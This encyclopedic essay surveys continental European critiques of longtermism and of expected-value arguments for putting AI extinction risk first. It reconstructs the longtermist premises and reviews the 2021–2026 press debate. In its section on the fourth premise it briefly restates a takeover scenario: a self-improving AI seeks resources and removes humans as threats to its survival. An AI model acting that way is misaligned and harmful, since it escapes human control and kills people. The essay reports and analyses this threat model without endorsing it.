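# Continental European philosophers' critiques of longtermism and of utilitarian arguments about AI risk

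## The longtermist argument for putting AI extinction risk first

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority today. Its defenders think in thousands or millions of years, while even far-sighted politicians plan in decades. Many of them conclude that preventing human extinction by artificial intelligence should come before almost everything else. Philosophers, theologians, historians and public intellectuals in continental Europe have resisted this conclusion, most visibly in 2022 and 2023, when William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX brought longtermism into the newspapers.

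A critic who opposes putting AI extinction risk first may think the danger is imaginary, or may think it is real but reject the longtermist's reason for ranking it first. To tell which position a critic holds, readers need to know the longtermist argument, which has more parts than its short versions include.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. Effective altruists became known for comparing charities, such as those that distribute antimalarial bednets, by how many lives a donation saves. Some of them later applied the same comparison to causes whose benefits lie centuries in the future, which is why the longtermist argument ends with an estimate of lives saved per hundred dollars.

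MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher and one of the movement's founders, proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. He first used it for the very demanding view that the value of our actions today depends most on their effects on the very long-run future. In his post *‘Longtermism’* he explains why he moved the name to a milder view, that the long-term future is *a* key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority. His reasons were partly tactical, since he expected the mild version to win support and the strong one to provoke pushback. He also noticed that environmentalists and feminists call something important without calling it the most important thing. When he looked for movements that do make that claim, totalitarian Marxism and fascism came to mind. In *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which includes contributions from supporters and critics, the editors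 Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad keep the mild definition.

The argument about AI ranks causes, so it needs strong longtermism or something close to it. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state that view most exactly in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, which begins about a hundred years from now, and delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. This thesis is about value, and a companion thesis covers what people ought to do. The decisions they mean are fairly narrow ones about how a society or a donor spends money that could go to any cause, and which career a person picks. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise describe the standard case as limited to a small set of risks in a small set of choice situations.

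An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically losing humanity's potential, so the term also covers catastrophes that people survive. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the notion its best-known treatment. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists extinction, permanent stagnation, a hopelessly flawed form of technological maturity, and ruin after a promising start. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth, which need not stay biologically human. He allows that permanently preventing any radical transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

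The last term, expected value, is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rescue has a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people and otherwise saves nobody. Its expected value is five lives, although neither outcome saves exactly five people. Someone who ranks acts by expected value will prefer this rescue to one that is certain to save four people.

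### The five premises

Put in order, the argument runs:

- (P1) Future people count as much as present people.
- (P2) There may be astronomically many of them.
- (P3) Value adds up across people, and we should maximise its expectation.
- (P4) AI poses a real risk of human extinction this century.
- (P5) Spending now can lower that risk.

The conclusion is that lowering the risk from AI should come before causes such as malaria or poverty. The list is a reconstruction, and several items combine claims that a critic might want to separate.

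P1 combines two claims. The first is that a benefit loses no value merely because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill assume this by setting the rate of pure time preference at zero, and they concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. Few moral philosophers favor a positive rate. The second claim, which Bostrom assumes, is that the value of a life does not depend on whether the person already exists or will exist only because of what we choose. This is much more contentious. Someone can agree that agony in the year 3000 is as bad as agony today and still think that nobody loses anything if merely possible people, who will exist only if we act in certain ways, never exist. On "person-affecting" views of this kind, extinction wrongs the people it kills but deprives nobody else.

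For P2, the expected number of future lives is large even on cautious assumptions. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion lives per century. That future would hold 10¹⁷ lives over its ten million centuries, so a 0.1% chance of it gives 10¹⁴ expected lives, or a hundred trillion. Including space settlement and conscious software makes the figure much higher. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ expected future lives. They also run the argument on a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which gives no credence to space settlement or digital minds.

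Because the scenarios behind those estimates differ by so many orders of magnitude, the largest one a person gives any credence tends to determine the total. In one scenario that Greaves and MacAskill borrow, biological humans fill the Milky Way and the future holds 10³⁶ lives. A credence of 0.01% in that scenario adds 10³² lives to the expected total, and it hardly matters how the remaining 99.99% is spread. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, observe that recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the future.

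P3 combines aggregation, which adds up benefits and harms to different people into one total, with the instruction to maximise the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill start by assuming both, then argue that their conclusion would hold even if either were weakened considerably. They are least sure about fanaticism, the worry that tiny chances of enormous value will outweigh any certain good. They also offer an argument for people who reject utilitarianism. They argue that even a moral theory with prohibitions (never torture) and prerogatives (you may save your own child first) should require choosing a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious prohibition rules it out and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Giving a fixed sum to AI safety instead of to bednets violates no prohibition and costs the donor nothing extra, so on this argument the donor ought to do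 it.

This argument does not rely on the utilitarian account of duty, so dismissing it as "just utilitarianism" does not by itself answer it. But it still adds up expected lives, as utilitarians do, to conclude that the stakes are very high. A critic who denies that lives add up in this way still has an objection.

On P4, Greaves and MacAskill describe two dangers. In the takeover scenario, an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities, then seeks resources and removes threats to its survival, including humans. In the entrenchment scenario, an authoritarian state builds such a system first and uses it to make its rule permanent. They cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe was 5%, and say that even a highly conservative assessment should assign at least a 0.1% risk over the coming century.

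"Extinction" describes these scenarios only loosely. Greaves and MacAskill class AI risk among outcomes in which a vast population continues to exist, perhaps spread across the stars, but is badly managed. They do so because, if a huge population will exist either way, AI safety work improves its members' lives, and even someone who sees no loss in the absence of merely possible people can care about that. But in the takeover scenario, the population might consist almost entirely of AI systems. The argument then works only for someone who grants that such systems could have lives that go well or badly, which many philosophers of any school would want to debate first.

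P5 has the weakest support of the five premises, as its defenders more or less admit. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, but they estimate that a billion dollars, carefully spent, would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. They add that the case depends on the field being neglected; in 2020 the one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus was spending under $30 million a year on it. P5 is about the effect of additional spending, so whether it is true can change as funding grows.

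### Bostrom's hundred million lives

The best-known illustration of the argument is also the simplest. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. That gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Now suppose somebody lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. One percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸. Multiply:

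10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

Bostrom argues that a reduction in risk too small for any instrument to detect has an expected value of at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad quotes this passage at the start of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series arguing that estimates of this kind are inflated.

Bostrom calls 10¹⁶ lives the most conservative of his figures. Another of his estimates, 10⁵² lives, allows for minds running on computers. He gives that estimate a 1% chance of being right and considers lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He writes that this reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually yield 10³⁰, so the published figure is too small by a factor of ten billion, yet correcting it doesn't change his conclusion. A good part of the dispute is over whether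 this shows that the argument is robust or that something has gone wrong with it.

The example uses the premises about future people and about adding up their lives (P1 to P3) to show what a reduction in risk would be worth if somebody could achieve it. It doesn't involve AI or money, and it doesn't establish whether anybody can reduce the risk, or at what price. Bostrom also qualifies the practical conclusion. His rule, "maxipok", tells people to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, but he calls it at best a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends.

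### AI safety against bednets

Greaves and MacAskill use bednets as the near-term comparison. Bednets save a life for around $4,000 on average, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they combine their estimate of a 0.1% risk of catastrophe with their estimate that spending a billion dollars would avert 1% of that risk.

0.1% × 1% = 0.001%

A billion dollars therefore buys an absolute reduction of one in 100,000. A hundred dollars, a ten-millionth of that sum, buys a reduction of one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹². The value of that reduction depends on how many future lives one expects.

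| Expected future lives | Expected lives per $100 on AI safety | Multiple of bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 40 million |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 | 4,000 |

These are the figures of the 2021 working paper, a version of which became the second chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*.

Critics sometimes misstate this argument. In *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay from the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, Yannick Fritz reports that Greaves and MacAskill assign a probability of 0.001% to an AI catastrophe, that a billion dollars could lower this by 1%, and that $100 would therefore save a trillion lives. Those inputs give ten billion lives, a hundredth of the figure he quotes. A catastrophe probability of 0.1% would give a trillion. Fritz has apparently mistaken the absolute reduction in risk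 for the risk itself. He also writes of funding "AI research", where Greaves and MacAskill mean research and policy work to make AI safer.

None of this affects his main objection, which is to making the comparison at all, and ten billion lives would outweigh the benefit of the bednets just as decisively. But the slip makes the case seem to start from a one-in-100,000 danger, when its authors start from one in a thousand and think the true figure is probably higher.

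Greaves and MacAskill calculate what it would take for bednets to do more good than spending on AI risk. They start with the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, put the risk from AI at 0.001%, and suppose that a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of that risk. Then $100 saves 0.001 lives, and bednets are 25 times better. They call this combination of inputs unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious. The central empirical question is whether they are right about that. Someone who finds these numbers no less reasonable than their main estimates can accept every moral premise and still favour funding bednets.

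### Three claims to keep apart

The *risk claim* is that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The *priority claim* is that reducing this risk should come before other causes. The *expected-value justification* is one argument for the priority claim, based on the number of future lives at stake.

People who hold all three tend to state them in one breath, but the claims come apart easily. MacAskill himself points out that one can care a lot about existential risk without caring much about the long term: if the chance of extinction this century is high and we can do a lot about it, then reducing it serves the present generation well enough. His point can be checked with his own paper's numbers. Put the roughly eight billion people now alive in place of the future lives. With a 0.1% risk, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 expected lives, about a third of what bednets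 achieve. With the 5% of the researchers' survey, it saves 0.4, which is sixteen times better than bednets. The two causes draw level at a risk of about 0.3%. (This flatters AI safety somewhat, since many people alive today will have died of other things before a catastrophe late in the century.)

So someone who thinks the danger is fairly large, and accepts the estimate of what money can do about it, does not need the astronomical numbers of future lives, which matter when the danger is small. A person can also accept the risk claim without adding up lives at all. Even some advocates of the priority claim start from other grounds. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* says that "our first priority should be to survive", because a surviving civilisation can still solve its other problems.

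One can also reject P4 while keeping longtermist ethics. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper on leading arguments for existential risk from AI, notes that doubts about those arguments bear on longtermism as a whole, because many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of the century. If the doubts hold up, the paper adds, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive as causes. These doubts count against P4, but a longtermist who accepted them could still apply the same expected-value reasoning to engineered pandemics.

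In practice, sceptics are spread across these positions. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Two speakers hold that assigning any probability to AI doom is invalid speculation, which undercuts the risk claim, or at least any number attached to it. Five complain that existential worries crowd out more concrete harms or that other threats outweigh them. Two more reason that if the danger is centuries away, later people will be better placed to deal with it. This last view accepts the danger for the sake of argument but denies the priority claim. The counts are far too small to show how common each view is, but they do show that scepticism about AI risk covers several different views.

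### Two senses of "continental"

"Continental philosophy" can mean philosophy done on the European mainland. In English-speaking departments it more often means a tradition that includes Hegel, the phenomenology of Husserl and Heidegger, existentialism, and the critical theory of Horkheimer and Adorno, which examines how ideas serve social domination. Philosophers usually contrast it with analytic philosophy, which favours explicit premises, fine distinctions and, where possible, formal tools, though Kant belongs to both traditions.

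Where a philosopher works is a poor guide to their tradition. Many philosophers in Munich, Groningen or Bergen work analytically, and not all of them oppose longtermism. Andreas Schmidt of Groningen helped extend it. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) argue that the standard case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual action. Some critics who use critical theory against longtermism live outside Europe. Fritz, writing in Karlsruhe, draws much of his material from English-language authors, including John Rawls, Bernard Williams and Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became one of the movement's most outspoken opponents.

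Used on its own, "continental" refers here to geography, so an analytic philosopher in Munich counts as a continental critic. Such critics are often the most useful because they tend to say which premise they reject. Phenomenology, existentialism and critical theory are referred to by name. Authors from elsewhere who argue in those traditions are included as allies of the European critics when those critics share or borrow their arguments.

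## How the European press debated longtermism in 2022 and 2023

The debate reached Germany nine months before MacAskill's book came out. On 7 November 2021 the website of *Der Spiegel* published *Einflussreiche Philosophie im Silicon Valley* (2021) by Christian Stöcker, who teaches at the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences. Stöcker asks in the subtitle whether longtermism is salvation or a danger. He suspects that its ultra-rich funders like it mainly as an excuse to ignore the suffering and dangers of the present and get on with their hobbies, since nothing less than "the potential of humanity" is at stake. The theologian Julian Müller later quoted this passage with approval.

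This is a suspicion about motives, and it does not refute any of the five premises of the longtermist argument. A billionaire may like a theory because it flatters his hobbies, and the theory may still be true. Later German critics nevertheless also approached longtermism through its funders.

Émile Torres had attacked longtermism twice in English that year before Stöcker's column appeared. The first piece, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), was published in Current Affairs in July. The second was an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, in which Torres calls longtermism quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. A post on the link-sharing site MetaFilter, *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021), linked to the *Aeon* essay on 24 October, two weeks before Stöcker's column. The dates don't prove that Stöcker had read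 Torres.

### MacAskill's book and its German translation

*What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the American philosopher Alice Crary describes a "blitz of largely positive media attention", with a profile in the *New Yorker*, a review on the cover of *Time* and an endorsement from Elon Musk. At least one well-known continental writer, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, also praised the book. He called its publication "a monumental event", according to an article that the Lifeboat Foundation (2022) reposted, and the German publisher printed his phrase at the front of its edition.

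In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill bases his case for longtermism on three short claims: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives better. In his review, Krister Bykvist of Stockholm University calls these claims "innocent-looking" and notes that MacAskill expects a moral revolution from them. Bykvist also quotes MacAskill's definition of longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is "a key priority of our time".

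In the German edition of MacAskill's book, *Was wir der Zukunft schulden* (Siedler, Munich, 2023), the same sentence makes it "die oberste moralische Priorität unserer Zeit", the *top* moral priority of our time. The translator replaced an indefinite article with a superlative, which turned the mild thesis into the strong one. MacAskill had worried about this difference when he moved the word "longtermism" to the milder view. Siedler's sponsored page in the weekly *der Freitag*, *Neue Technologien, Umgang mit Krisen, Werte*, repeats the superlative as praise, in a line it credits to "voices from the net".

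So a German reader who objected to ranking the far future above everything else was objecting to a sentence that MacAskill did not write in this book, although he and Greaves defend a very similar claim in their paper. But the translation doesn't explain every strong reading of longtermism, since Müller cites the New York edition and also defines longtermism as the view that an action's influence on the long-term future is the decisive factor in judging it.

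German readers could also find concessions in the book that its critics seldom mention. MacAskill offers two reasons to give people alive today more weight than future people. We have special relationships with our families, friends and fellow citizens, and we benefit from what our contemporaries do for us, which gives us a reason to repay them. He also admits that longtermism did not appeal to him at first. He thought that real people had enough real problems, and that speculation about the distant future was a distraction from them, like science fiction. Several of the book's European critics later raised the same objection without acknowledging that he had considered it.

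Stöcker returned to the subject in *Der Spiegel* on 1 January. *Bücher über die Zukunft* (2023) pairs MacAskill with the German business journalist Ulrike Herrmann, who argues that stopping climate change will require an end to economic growth. In the title, Stöcker calls their books two spectacular visions and adds that both are wrong. He thus rejected longtermism without siding with its critics on the anti-capitalist left.

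### FTX

By then, the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022 had drawn longtermism into a scandal. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been longtermism's most generous new donor, and FTX financed a Future Fund that promised to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion in a year, in MacAskill's words, "to improve the future of humanity". *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, quotes text messages, later made public in a court case, in which Musk asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" The essay also recounts that after the collapse MacAskill distanced himself from Bankman-Fried on Twitter and then stayed off the platform until June 2023. Nicholas Beckstead, the philosopher who ran the Future Fund, resigned with his whole team.

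A donor's fraud is relevant to whether the public can trust the people who asked it to accept their estimates, though not to how many people will live in the year 10,000 or whether their lives count. The longtermist argument depends heavily on estimates. P5, the claim that spending now can lower the risk, rests on expert judgement. Someone who watched these experts misjudge their main donor has some reason to discount that judgement, but only a limited one, because professional investors misjudged him too.

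### The pause letter and Torres in Hannover

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Musk signed it. On 30 April the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org published its interview with Torres, *An odd and peculiar ideology*. Esther Menhard's introduction to the interview discusses Musk, the institute and the letter.

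Torres is an American who had written for the Future of Life Institute and worked as a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil before becoming a critic. In 2023 Torres was also a doctoral student at Leibniz University Hannover, which gave German editors a former insider at a German university. In the interview, which netzpolitik.org published in English, Torres made the same arguments that American and British readers had been hearing since 2021, so it was not a distinctly German contribution to the debate.

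Torres sees two dangers in longtermism. One is that it makes any disaster short of an existential catastrophe look trivial. Torres reminds Menhard that Bostrom called the world wars and the AIDS pandemic "mere ripples" on the scale of the whole human future. Torres thinks the prospect of enormous future populations draws attention away from people who are poor or threatened now.

Torres illustrates the reasoning by comparing the 1.3 billion people in multidimensional poverty with 0.0001% of the 10⁵⁸ people who might one day exist. That fraction is 10⁵² people, far more than any conceivable programme against poverty could help. But 10⁵⁸ is Bostrom's figure for a universe full of simulated minds. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, which leaves such minds out, is 10¹⁴ lives, and 0.0001% of that is only a hundred million people, so Torres's example would then favour helping the poor.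 The example therefore works against longtermists who take the largest numbers seriously. Greaves and MacAskill's own comparison of AI safety with bednets still favours AI safety on the restricted estimate, because they compare what each dollar buys, a calculation Torres doesn't discuss.

The other danger, Torres argues, is that people who believe utopia is within reach, and that its value is astronomical, may decide they have to kill whoever stands in the way. Earlier utopian movements did so, and Torres thinks longtermism has the same elements and that one true believer in the wrong situation would be enough to lead to violence.

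Torres offers this as a prediction about believers and gives no example of a longtermist who has acted this way. The prediction is more plausible for some versions of longtermism than for others. A strict total utilitarian has no principled objection to killing a million people for a sufficiently large gain, but Greaves and MacAskill's argument for non-utilitarians applies only where there is no serious prohibition against the act, so it could never justify murder. Torres would presumably reply that someone who sees the end of the world approaching won't consider which version of the theory they hold, and that seems a fair worry about any doctrine with very high stakes.

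In the same interview, Torres complains that utilitarians treat persons as containers for value and says that the Kantian view, on which persons are ends in themselves, seems better. Torres also finds the longtermist picture of the future impoverished, arguing that people can cherish, protect and sustain what they value as well as maximise it.

Torres never says whether a superintelligent machine could kill everyone. Most of the scepticism about that comes from the framing. Menhard writes that AI is "supposedly" threatening humanity, and one subheading refers to the "phantasma" of superintelligence. Torres does doubt that digital people are possible, since consciousness may require biological tissue. If digital people are impossible, fewer future lives are at stake, but that has no bearing on whether an AI system could kill people who already exist.

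### The TESCREAL label

Around this time Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named this cluster of ideas TESCREAL. The acronym, as *Homo Algorithmicus* in The Point explains, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, and the Extropians were an early organised branch of the movement. Singularitarians expect superintelligent machines to bring an abrupt break in history, while cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through the universe. "Rationalism" here refers to an online community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason better, and has little to do with Descartes or Leibniz.

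The label expresses the historical claim that these movements share members, funders and hopes. Even *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a hostile critique in Asterisk, partly concedes this point, granting that the concept is at its best when it brings out the philosophical background of Silicon Valley conversations, above all about AI.

The label is a poor argument because readers can't infer from it what someone thinks should be done about AI. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants it to go faster. The two were on opposite sides of the question that mattered most in spring 2023, whether to pause.

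It also ties together beliefs that a person can hold separately. Someone can reject human enhancement and have no interest in settling space, yet still think that preventing extinction matters enormously because of the billions of ordinary people who would live on Earth over the coming millennia. Greaves and MacAskill designed their restricted estimate for such a reader. If the idea of existential risk did come out of transhumanism, that would explain much about who holds it and what they hope for, but critics would still have to refute each premise separately.

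Menhard's interview and Müller's essay both group the ideas in much the same way as the acronym does, though neither uses it. Müller says he deliberately writes of "intelligent life originating on Earth" because most thinkers influenced by longtermism are transhumanists.

### The extinction statement and a theologian's answer

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI.

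The sentence makes the risk claim and a mild version of the priority claim. It doesn't mention future generations, and someone who cares only about people now alive could readily sign it. Some signatories were longtermists, but a critic who responded by refuting longtermism addressed only one possible reason for the statement.

Müller, then a doctoral student in practical theology at Tübingen, published his answer in the online theological magazine feinschwarz.net. It appeared that summer or later, since his notes cite a web page he consulted on 5 June. The title translates as "AI Will Kill Us All!", and he promises to explain the intellectual background of the excitement at the time.

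In his most original passage, Müller reads longtermism as a philosophy of history, with a story of progress that even Hegel would have marvelled at. Industrial modernity is the thesis, a present on the edge of the abyss is the antithesis, and a radiant future in which humanity transcends itself is the synthesis. In this story, once humanity survives the present danger, its breakthrough is permanent. Müller objects that longtermists have quietly turned an uncertain future into an expected development, and he contrasts this with an essay by the Catholic theologian Karl Rahner titled "The Future Remains Dark".

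This is a perceptive account of the longtermist mood but a less fair account of the argument, because the expected-value calculation works even if the radiant future is unlikely. A chance of one in a thousand is enough, and critics of fanaticism object to exactly that.

Müller uses the climate crisis as a test case and accuses longtermists of playing it down. He also doubts P4, the claim that AI poses a real risk of extinction. He writes that longtermists have built up, or perhaps "hyped", a super-AI as the number one threat, and that this threat lacks the broad scientific certainty that exists about climate change. Müller thus criticizes both the ethics of longtermism and the evidence for the danger. In the netzpolitik.org interview, Torres attacked the ethics but left open whether the danger was real.

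According to his notes, he takes the longtermist position from Bostrom, Beckstead, MacAskill and Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is a standard statement of it. He quotes two critics of longtermism at length, Stöcker and Torres, whose *Aeon* essay he translates himself. His German-language sources, including Rahner, mostly write about other subjects. The philosopher Hans Jonas writes about responsibility for the technological age, and two political scientists write about what they call the "imperial mode of living". Much of what is new in the essay comes from these German-language writers.

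### Beckstead on lives in rich and poor countries

One charge in Müller's essay is repeated so often that it needs a full check. It starts from Peter Singer's thought experiment about a small child drowning in a shallow pond. You would ruin your clothes to wade in and save the child, and Singer argues that you owe the same help to children far away. According to Müller, Beckstead's doctoral thesis openly recommends letting Singer's child drown if it comes from the global South, because children from there contribute little to the economic growth and groundbreaking inventions that humanity needs to avert destruction by a super-AI. Müller calls this literally perverse, since the people who are apparently not worth opting for already suffer most from climate change. His verb, "opting for", recalls the "option for the poor" of Catholic social teaching.

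The thesis is Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), and Müller's page reference is correct. On page 11 Beckstead discusses "ripple effects", the indirect consequences that ordinary actions have for the far future. He writes that saving lives in poor countries may have much smaller ripple effects than doing so in rich ones, because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. He therefore finds it more plausible than before that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important than saving a ...".

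In the passage, Beckstead compares two rescues and says which would have better consequences. He doesn't recommend letting anyone die. Müller added the pond, the drowning child and the super-AI. In Singer's example, the alternative to saving the child is keeping your clothes dry, and nothing in the thesis suggests that this could ever outweigh a life. Müller also left out the qualification at the end of the passage and presented a tentative judgement as open advocacy.

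Beckstead also limits his claim at the start of the thesis, where he says that words like "important" and "better" refer only to good and bad consequences for the world in general. On page 9 he sets aside special obligations and issues of justice, which he calls good questions that he has no quick answers to. He also says that nobody currently knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach.

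Longtermists had answered the charge well before Müller repeated it. Torres made the passage notorious in 2021 by arguing that it lends support to white supremacy. Defenders replied that Beckstead gives every life the same value in itself and is asking only about side effects, namely whether the person saved is in a position to help prevent later catastrophes. They added that other things are never equal in practice, because a donation goes much further in a poor country. They also pointed to Beckstead's conduct. While writing the thesis, he co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty from a student income of about $20,000.

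The point about cost is strong. If saving a life in a rich country costs a hundred times as much as saving one with bednets, then for the money to do more good in the rich country, the ripple effects would have to make saving that life more than a hundred times as valuable. Nothing in the thesis suggests a gap that large. The point about Beckstead's conduct is weaker, because a generous man can still publish a bad argument.

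But cost doesn't settle every case. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a medicine and two patients who will die without it, one from a rich country and one from a poor country. Other things are equal here, and Beckstead's reasoning implies that giving the dose to the patient from the rich country will probably do more good. Torres's reply to the defenders was aimed at cases like this. Torres argued that a theory that ranks the two lives this way, even in principle, is flawed, even if there are practical reasons to send the money to poor countries.

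Given what he sets aside on page 9, Beckstead could answer that he ranked only the consequences and that justice may require the doctor to toss a coin. A utilitarian who thinks only consequences matter can't give this answer. Such a utilitarian faces the problem even without longtermism, because counting the economic benefits that a rescued person brings to others, even over ten years, gives the same ranking. Looking millions of years ahead potentially makes the gap much larger.

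Müller's charge misreports what Beckstead wrote, but it points to a better objection. The passage shows what can happen when the value of saving people depends partly on their usefulness to others.

### AFP's report from Paris

In August 2023 the French news agency AFP published a report on the dispute, datelined Paris. English-language papers printed it in countries as far apart as Turkey, where the Hürriyet Daily News ran it as *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate*, and Taiwan, where it appeared in the Taipei Times (2023). The report quoted an American who studied in Germany about philosophers in Oxford and investors in California.

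Torres is again the main source. The report repeats the warning about utopias in which the ends justify the means and says critics think the obsession with extinction distracts from data theft and biased algorithms. It adds that Musk and Altman, who signed open letters on extinction, stand to gain if people believe only their products can save them.

AFP's strongest evidence is Yudkowsky's reply to a Twitter user who asked him in March 2023 how many people could die to stop a superintelligent machine. He said there only needed to be enough people left "to form a viable reproductive population". This is one of the few places in the press debate where someone on the other side says more or less what Torres accuses longtermists of thinking. A person who cared only about those now alive could accept some deaths to prevent more, but would have no reason to set the limit at the minimum from which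 humanity can recover. That limit makes sense only if future people together matter more than those now alive.

AFP's summary of longtermism is less reliable. In the version printed by Hürriyet Daily News, longtermists argue that we owe each future human the same duty as anyone alive today. In the first chapter of his book, MacAskill had given special relationships and reciprocity as reasons to think otherwise. The summary is much closer to the impartial calculation in his paper with Greaves than to his book, the bestseller that had brought longtermism into the news.

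### Other countries

Responses in other countries were more mixed than the German ones. They included Bregman's praise and Bykvist's review. The Italian journal *Philosophical Inquiries* published a review in English in which B.V.E. Hyde (2023) accuses MacAskill of borrowing from Kant without noticing that Kant was speaking of conscious persons with moral autonomy. A Polish monthly made the longtermists its theme of the month and printed a long interview with Bostrom. These are single texts, so they don't show how any country's press as a whole received longtermism.

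### After 2023

After 2023 the continental discussion focused more on the politics of the technology industry and less on the number of future lives. At the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2024, a speaker described longtermism as an ideology behind the political ambitions of Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, and said that it promises a better future through AI but brings more inequality. Stöcker had raised a similar suspicion about rich funders three years earlier, but by the time of the congress the funders were close to government.

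Nosthoff and Maschewski (2025), writing in the Hamburg journal *Mittelweg 36*, describe an authoritarian shift in Silicon Valley. They quote Musk's view that perhaps the biggest existential danger to humanity is an AI with the "woke mind virus" programmed into it. Musk's usage has little to do with Bostrom's definition, which refers to extinction and the permanent loss of potential. People were still using the vocabulary of existential risk, but without the argument that had given it a precise meaning, and a critic of Musk in 2025 could dispute the phrase without encountering an expected-value calculation.

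In *El apocalipsis*, the Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez (2026) treats AI, along with the climate crisis, war and authoritarianism, as a source of a revived story about the end of the world that mixes technology and political power with old religious images. He recalls that Heidegger said, in an interview *Der Spiegel* printed after his death, that only a god could still save us from the rule of technology. Diéguez writes that this sounded pessimistic and technophobic then, and that the magnates of Silicon Valley are saying it today. He also discusses a *Guardian* article by Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, so in 2026 a Spanish essay was still drawing on critics who write in English.

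## Kantian objections to adding up lives

In the netzpolitik.org interview, Torres said that the Kantian view of persons seemed better than the utilitarian one, but did not elaborate. Reaching a verdict on longtermism from that view requires further argument. Immanuel Kant wrote a good deal about what people owe one another and about the progress of the species, but he never asked what anyone should do for 10¹⁶ people who may never exist.

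### Price and dignity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant holds that a thing has either a price or a dignity. It has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, and dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. He says that skill and hard work have a market price, and that wit has a more sentimental kind of price. Only morality, and human beings insofar as they are capable of it, have dignity. Dignity differs from even a very high price, because enough of other goods would eventually match any price.

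The book's best-known rule is to treat humanity, in yourself and in others, never merely as a means but always at the same time as an end. The word "merely" matters because the rule allows people to use each other in ordinary ways, such as buying bread from a baker. Kant's example of a violation is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he won't. The lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing, because it works only while the lender doesn't know. Treating people as ends also includes helping them with their own aims, though Kant leaves everyone a lot of latitude over whom to help and how much.

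Kant adds that a person is an end that already exists and limits what we may do, not an end that we should bring about. Longtermists who speak of the lives "lost" to extinction treat people more like ends to bring about. The arguments below apply Kant's ideas against P1 (future people count as much as present people) and P3 (value adds up across people and we should maximise its expectation), though Kant made none of these arguments himself.

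### Persons as containers of value

- Nothing is an equivalent for a person, and that includes other persons.
- A sum of lives treats each life as equivalent to any other that contains as much welfare.
- So a sum of lives misdescribes the value of persons, and nobody should decide how to treat them by maximising it.

Suppose a hospital can either keep a forty-year-old woman alive or spend the money on fertility treatment that will lead to two births. The children will have more years ahead of them than she has, so the total is higher if she dies. Most people would find that swap grotesque, and according to the argument, this is because the children do not replace her.

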